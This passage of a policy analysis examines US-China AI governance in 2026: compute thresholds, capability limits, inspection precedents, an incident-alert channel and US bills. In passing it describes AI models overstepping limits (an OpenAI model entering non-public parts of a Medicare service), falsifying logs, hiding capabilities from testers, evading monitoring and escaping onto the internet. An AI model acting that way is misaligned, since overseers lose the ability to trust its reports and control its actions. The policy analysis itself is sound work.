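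Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These included some that set performance records. Many outsiders had thought frontier models needed more computation. Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms.

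A rule that applies only above 10²⁶ operations would miss those models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, relying on that threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He says Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

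MIRI's limit is a hundredth of 10²⁶ operations, so it could still cover many of these models. The disclosure weakens the search for secret projects more than it weakens the limit. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about four months, and 1,000 would need a little over three years. With algorithms six times as efficient, the smaller cluster could produce an equally capable model in about six months. After another year of progress at that rate, it would need about a month. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, but are unsure whether the agencies can find clusters of 1,000.

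backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on watching computing power. *AI 2040* would have companies publish their better algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. That assumption now looks weaker. One reply points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that what matters is how much computation the dangerous abilities need. That is correct, but if algorithms keep improving, it only delays the problem.

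Some regulators worry instead that a fixed threshold will cover too many models. Epoch AI projects that the number covered will grow as developers use more computation, so governments will have to either regulate a large number of models or raise the threshold. Raising it would keep the work manageable, but the rule would then miss small models that better algorithms had made dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended updating such thresholds and using other measures alongside them, and Kaplan's figures make that advice more urgent.

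### Limiting capability instead

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. If a developer finds out after training that a model is over the limit, the model already exists and someone could steal or misuse it. A limit on capability therefore works better as a condition for taking the next step, such as using the model for research, than as a ban on creating the model.

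Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies base their limits partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. A company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could better understand and monitor its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's figures. He thinks loss is a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a limit based on loss would ignore everything the model learned later.

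A limit on a model's loss can miss large differences in capability. Radar Digital reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Kaplan warns that limiting only loss could push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which might make alignment harder.

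The two kinds of measure also give different rates of AI improvement. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but measures of capability don't show a similar acceleration. Researchers don't yet agree on why. OpenAI might therefore have had to slow down sharply in 2026 under a limit on loss, but not under a limit on capability.

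Anthropic would combine tests of what finished models can do with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much of the research AI does. This combination would be harder to game than a single number, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A model that suspects it is being tested could also hide what it can do.

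Capability limits still seem better than a fixed limit on computation for a pacing deal among companies with embedded evaluators, because the evaluators can test the models and argue about the results. Governments that distrust each other would have more trouble agreeing on what a test showed, but they can at least count each other's chips. An agreement between the United States and China would probably need both kinds of limit. Inspectors would use the amount of computation to choose which projects to look at, and the test results to decide what those projects may do next. The computation threshold would have to be low and keep falling.

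### Nuclear inspection and threats of sabotage

Governments already accept much of what an AI treaty would need. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving factories where the other side had made such missiles.

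But a data centre might serve customers in the morning and, after a change of software, train a forbidden model in the afternoon, whereas a nuclear power station can't switch to making bombs that way. Copying a model's weights also leaves the original in place, so inspectors couldn't detect the theft by noticing something missing, as they can with uranium.

Nuclear treaties have also survived failures that MIRI thinks an AI treaty could not survive. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it, but people generally credit the treaty with limiting their spread. Nuclear inspection is therefore a better precedent for a pacing deal, which mainly has to stop cheaters from getting far ahead, than for a halt that can't fail even once.

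Negotiators have sometimes restricted only what they could check. The 1963 test ban allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. An early AI agreement could likewise cover only clusters of more than 10,000 chips. It would leave gaps, but governments could sign it before they had solved every inspection problem. Signing early matters because a compute limit would be badly out of date within two years, and the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

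Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a kind of deterrence that needs no treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one country tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, starting with spying and cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Each country would know this and hold back. They call the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

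Such threats don't depend on trust, and governments could use them to discourage a race while diplomats negotiated. Their main weakness is that nobody has agreed what would justify carrying them out. China might see a new American data centre meant only to serve customers as a bid for dominance. It might also miss the real danger, because an AI company can make rapid progress in software without building anything. A treaty would define the violations in advance and give the accused five days to explain itself before anyone resorted to force.

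MIRI's treaty also ultimately relies on threats. Better algorithms would weaken both approaches by making forbidden projects harder to find. The military strikes that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents were against Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so the strikes are weak evidence of whether the United States or China would dare to bomb the other's data centres, or would believe that the other might.

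Iran's nuclear programme shows how inspection and sabotage can work together. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy many of its centrifuges in 2010. Iran accepted limits in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, and in 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Inspectors had learned of some of Iran's undeclared nuclear work from other countries' spies. An AI agreement would probably also depend on intelligence agencies, and would need rules for cases where spies and inspectors disagreed.

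## How far governments have come

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about AI accidents, but not to limit how fast either develops AI. This is the lowest of the six levels of cooperation, and they hadn't publicly settled how the warnings would work.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

In September, American and Chinese officials discussed AI for the first time in their regular trade talks, during a round in New York. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, led the discussion, according to the Chinese state television report *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (央视新闻). Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The talks didn't cover American export controls on chips.

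Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, and the two governments described the outcome almost identically. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's potential benefits and its dangers, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Donald Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. The dialogue therefore covers today's AI too.

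The Chinese version has "AI" in place of "SI". It calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promises "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". It also puts the next exchange "in November 2026", while the White House wrote "by November 2026". AI is seventh in the Chinese list of eight results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

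Neither China nor the United States promised to restrict anything. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs. But it quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thinks regular contact between officials could keep relations stable for longer. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

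In a September commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan connects the incident channel with a near miss in the spring. An intelligence analyst in US special operations had used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and realised it was baseless. CNN revealed the story on September 18, two days before the New York talks.

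The dates are weak evidence that the near miss led to the channel, because officials had presumably planned the talks earlier. But the episode illustrates what the channel might be for. People believed a false report and nearly boarded another country's ship because of it, although nobody had lost control of an AI system and the chatbot had no hidden aims. A way for governments to explain such mistakes quickly would be worth having even if AI takeover were impossible.

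### What the channel still lacks

As of mid-November, public statements about the U.S.-China channel didn't cover who would staff it, which incidents the two governments would report, or what either should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The threshold for reporting matters most, because it determines whether the channel would carry any information about misalignment. In June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It isn't obvious that the American government would have to tell China about this, and Australia wouldn't be told through a channel between Washington and Beijing. The hypothetical company's six edited logs are even less likely to be reported, since they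 harmed nobody outside the company. But they might be the more useful warning if Chinese models were doing the same thing.

Wang Zhiyuan thinks the main dispute is over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. China wants equal rules and doesn't want the United States to set the threshold alone. An American definition might cover every cyberattack that used a Chinese model but leave out a model's escape inside an American laboratory.

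Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, spoke to someone involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists three subjects on which the November session could make progress:

- **Grading risks.** The two sides would define a major risk and decide which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control.
- **Reporting incidents.** They would settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that doesn't report.
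- **Widening the discussion.** China would take a full part in discussions of AI governance, and more countries would have a say.

The second subject, disclosing incidents, is the most demanding. A government that faced a penalty for hiding an incident would first need to know about incidents at its own companies, so it would probably need domestic reporting rules. A reporting deadline can't help much with an incident that nobody has noticed, and Anthropic took seven months to find one of its own.

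### What the leaders added in November

In a November 10 speech on the American plans for the dialogue, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would begin the second level of cooperation, shared safety standards. But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). China's public summary also didn't mention testing.

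It is unclear whether officials held the session planned for November. The governments hadn't announced a date by November 17. A November 24 caption in 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still describes the session as due that month. Officials may have met around the leaders' summit in Shenzhen on November 19 without publishing anything. Either way, the session hasn't produced any public rules for the channel.

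After Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't be autonomous in major military actions. This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement could prevent some disasters, but it doesn't limit what AI companies may build. It is also hard to check, because a general who approves each of an AI's recommendations within seconds is technically involved.

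The public evidence for this agreement is mostly Bessent's account. The Chinese account of the meeting, in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named super intelligence as an area for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy.

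Trump and Xi meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they will probably have to settle tariff cuts and the fate of their trade truce there, which may leave little time for AI.

### What American law could do

The American government would find it hard to promise China a limit that it couldn't impose on its own companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 29, is voluntary, so it can't hold back a company that refuses to take part. Companies have mostly kept voluntary promises that required little sacrifice, but slowing down a lot would require more sacrifice.

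Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three of them, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a fourth, but none of the four is law.

| Proposal | Could the government block a model? | Could it limit the pace of development? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Only by blocking models. The bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
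| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Yes. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Only by refusing or delaying approval |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Yes. The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Yes. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits | Yes. It would pause advanced AI development |

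The MONITOR Act would seem to help most with the hypothetical company's ambiguous evidence, because a regulator could withhold approval until someone explained the six log edits. But requiring approval before release wouldn't by itself stop the company's researchers from using the model every day.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the law Amodei wants. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This partly answers Karpf's question about who would pay the evaluators, though a government salary may not keep them from taking jobs in the industry. The act would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

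Its weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in June 2027 (an optimistic guess), those measures would begin in December 2028. Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI can do all AI research is the end of 2028. If the world's AI computing power kept doubling every seven months, it would be about six times as large after 18 months.

All these proposals lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both houses, which makes a strong law more likely. It would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

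### Europe and the United Nations

The European Union already has some of the powers that Congress is debating. Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU law's exemption for research covers companies' internal tests, and the attack on Hugging Face began in such a test.

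In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and governments discuss it at the dialogue, but neither can give orders to a developer.

The UN is unlikely to gain such authority soon. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). China has the opposite preference. Three days earlier, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. Mao replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that countries shouldn't divide over it by ideology or form closed, exclusive groups (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026).

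Mao's answer is also relevant to Amodei's plan, which includes coordination among democracies. China might see that as one more exclusive group, although the plan's restrictions would fall on American companies first. But a forum that includes everyone can take years to agree on anything. The two governments that matter most to a slowdown can negotiate now and bring in other countries later.

### Starting with shared warning signs

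Before asking anyone to slow down, the United States and China could agree on which events should worry them both, such as an AI agent escaping onto the internet or a model falsifying the records that its testers rely on. EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, points to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He argues that the United States and China lack common criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond. One government might therefore mistake a technical accident for an attack.

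An escaped agent that hijacks Chinese servers would look a lot like American hacking. If the two governments had already agreed on what evidence to exchange after such an event, China would have some reason to believe an American explanation. Such an agreement would be useful even to governments that intend to keep racing.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even that. Distrust hasn't stopped the talks so far. On September 8, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, and China still came to the talks in New York less than two weeks later.

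Yuyuan Tantian adds that governments need to report incidents to build a record of cases, and need that record to learn how risks develop. This is probably the best argument for starting small. Many people in both governments may not believe that AI could take over, and a few years of shared incident reports could change their minds more than any essay by an American executive.

The drawback is that nobody has to act when a warning sign appears. Even Anthropic's evidence of dangerous abilities turned out to be ambiguous, and two rival governments would probably find it harder to agree on what a sign meant than the staff of one company did. They could reduce the problem by deciding beforehand what each sign would trigger, perhaps a joint investigation or a pause of a few weeks. But they would then be negotiating what amounts to a pacing deal, with the same difficulty in checking that the other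 side had really paused.

There is also some Chinese interest in shared standards. In an opinion article for 财新网, Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had raised a similar subject two weeks earlier. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising in an assessment published after Trump's visit to Beijing in May. These are hopeful signs, but Abiri, Mao and Xi were all talking about making AI safe or governing it together, and none of them proposed that China develop AI more slowly.

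### A bargain with China

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that a slowdown needs more than goodwill, because China won't accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The essay says the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides. The obvious target is trade in what Chinese AI developers need, especially advanced chips.

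The premise is plausible because an equal limit on both countries can affect them differently. Suppose China is nine months behind the United States, and both sides agree that AI may improve only half as fast as before. China would never catch up, because its models would improve no faster than the American ones. A ceiling on capability would let China catch up, because American developers would have to stop when they reached it. American officials would therefore prefer a limit on speed and Chinese officials a ceiling, even if they worried equally about losing control of AI. A halt is a kind of ceiling, so in this one respect China might find it easier to accept than a limit on speed.

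A threat could work by making refusal worse for China. Suppose winning the race is worth 10, losing it is worth nothing, and racing carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe worth −10 to each side. With an even chance of winning, racing is worth 3.5 to each country (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10), so China would refuse a deal that left it second and was worth only 3 to it. If throttling cut China's chance of winning to 30%, racing would be worth only 1.7 to China, and it would prefer the same deal.

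But racing would then be worth 5.3 to the United States, up from 3.5. The better the threat works, the more tempted American leaders will be to carry it out and keep racing. Chinese leaders will know this and may doubt that a concession would end the pressure. The threat is therefore more convincing if it comes with a believable offer, such as access to more chips under inspection or a ceiling that lets China catch up.

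In November, the American government did more to pressure China than to offer it incentives. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The most advanced chip that Nvidia may sell to China under licence is still the H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes that the summit left open. If the American government won't discuss chips and AI safety together, it can't offer China access to chips in exchange for cooperation on safety.

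How much the pressure hurts China is also uncertain. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips, though he thinks those are probably many years behind. If he's right about the gap, access to better American chips would be a valuable incentive. If the gap is smaller than he thinks, the threat will weaken every year as China makes more of the chips it needs, and inspectors will lose one of their best ways of tracking chips.

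China can also restrict trade. In 2025, it responded to American tariffs by limiting exports of rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need, and in September the White House was still trying to get shipments back to an appropriate level. A trade war over AI could damage both economies before it slowed either country's research. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that sees its lead as a safety measure will be reluctant to give up any of it in negotiations.

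Shared warning signs and Salib's bargain can be combined. Warning signs could persuade leaders that the risk is real, which would make an agreement worth more to both sides, and the bargain would deal with who gains from the agreement. Warnings alone leave China with a reason to catch up first. Leaders who don't believe in the danger also have no reason to want a slowdown if trade pressure is the only thing pushing them towards one.

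### What each position still needs

Governments have agreed on the first level of cooperation but haven't shown that it works. Parts of the second exist inside the European Union and a few American states, but not between the United States and China. At the third level, some companies have delayed training, each on its own terms. There is no agreement at the top three levels.

| Position | What exists | What is missing |
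| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary care is enough | Companies' safety frameworks, some binding rules, and an agreement to report incidents | Staff, thresholds and deadlines for the incident channel, and federal rules for careless companies |
| Developers should slow down together | Endorsements by the heads of the largest companies, and short delays that companies chose for themselves | A limit that they all accept, legal permission to coordinate, an American law to enforce it, and a deal with China that inspectors can check |
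| Governments should halt AI development | A dialogue in which someone could propose it | Support from both governments, then registers of chips, inspections, limits on research, and consequences for countries that refuse |

People who think ordinary care is enough could get most of what they want within a year or two. Deciding who answers the phone and what counts as an incident is routine diplomatic work, and it wouldn't put either country behind in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would also want money and laws to make hospitals, schools and power grids harder to attack, which governments can provide without China's agreement.

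Supporters of pacing need an American law first. The SAFE AI Act would give the government power to limit the growth of AI capabilities, but it is still a draft with one Republican supporter. In the meantime, the companies could agree on a limit if the government protected them from competition law. Such a limit might hold for several months before Chinese developers came close. A slowdown of several years would need a deal with China that covered chips, inspections and China's place in the AI race, and the two governments haven't publicly begun to negotiate one.

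Governments are furthest from doing what MIRI wants. The incident channel could become one of the early steps that Scher and colleagues suggest on the path to a halt, but Trump and Xi haven't announced the others, such as a joint promise about cyberattacks or notice of large training runs. Both leaders would also have to want a halt. In Shenzhen, Trump asked for more cooperation on superintelligence, but the next day his Treasury secretary said American companies had to stay ahead.
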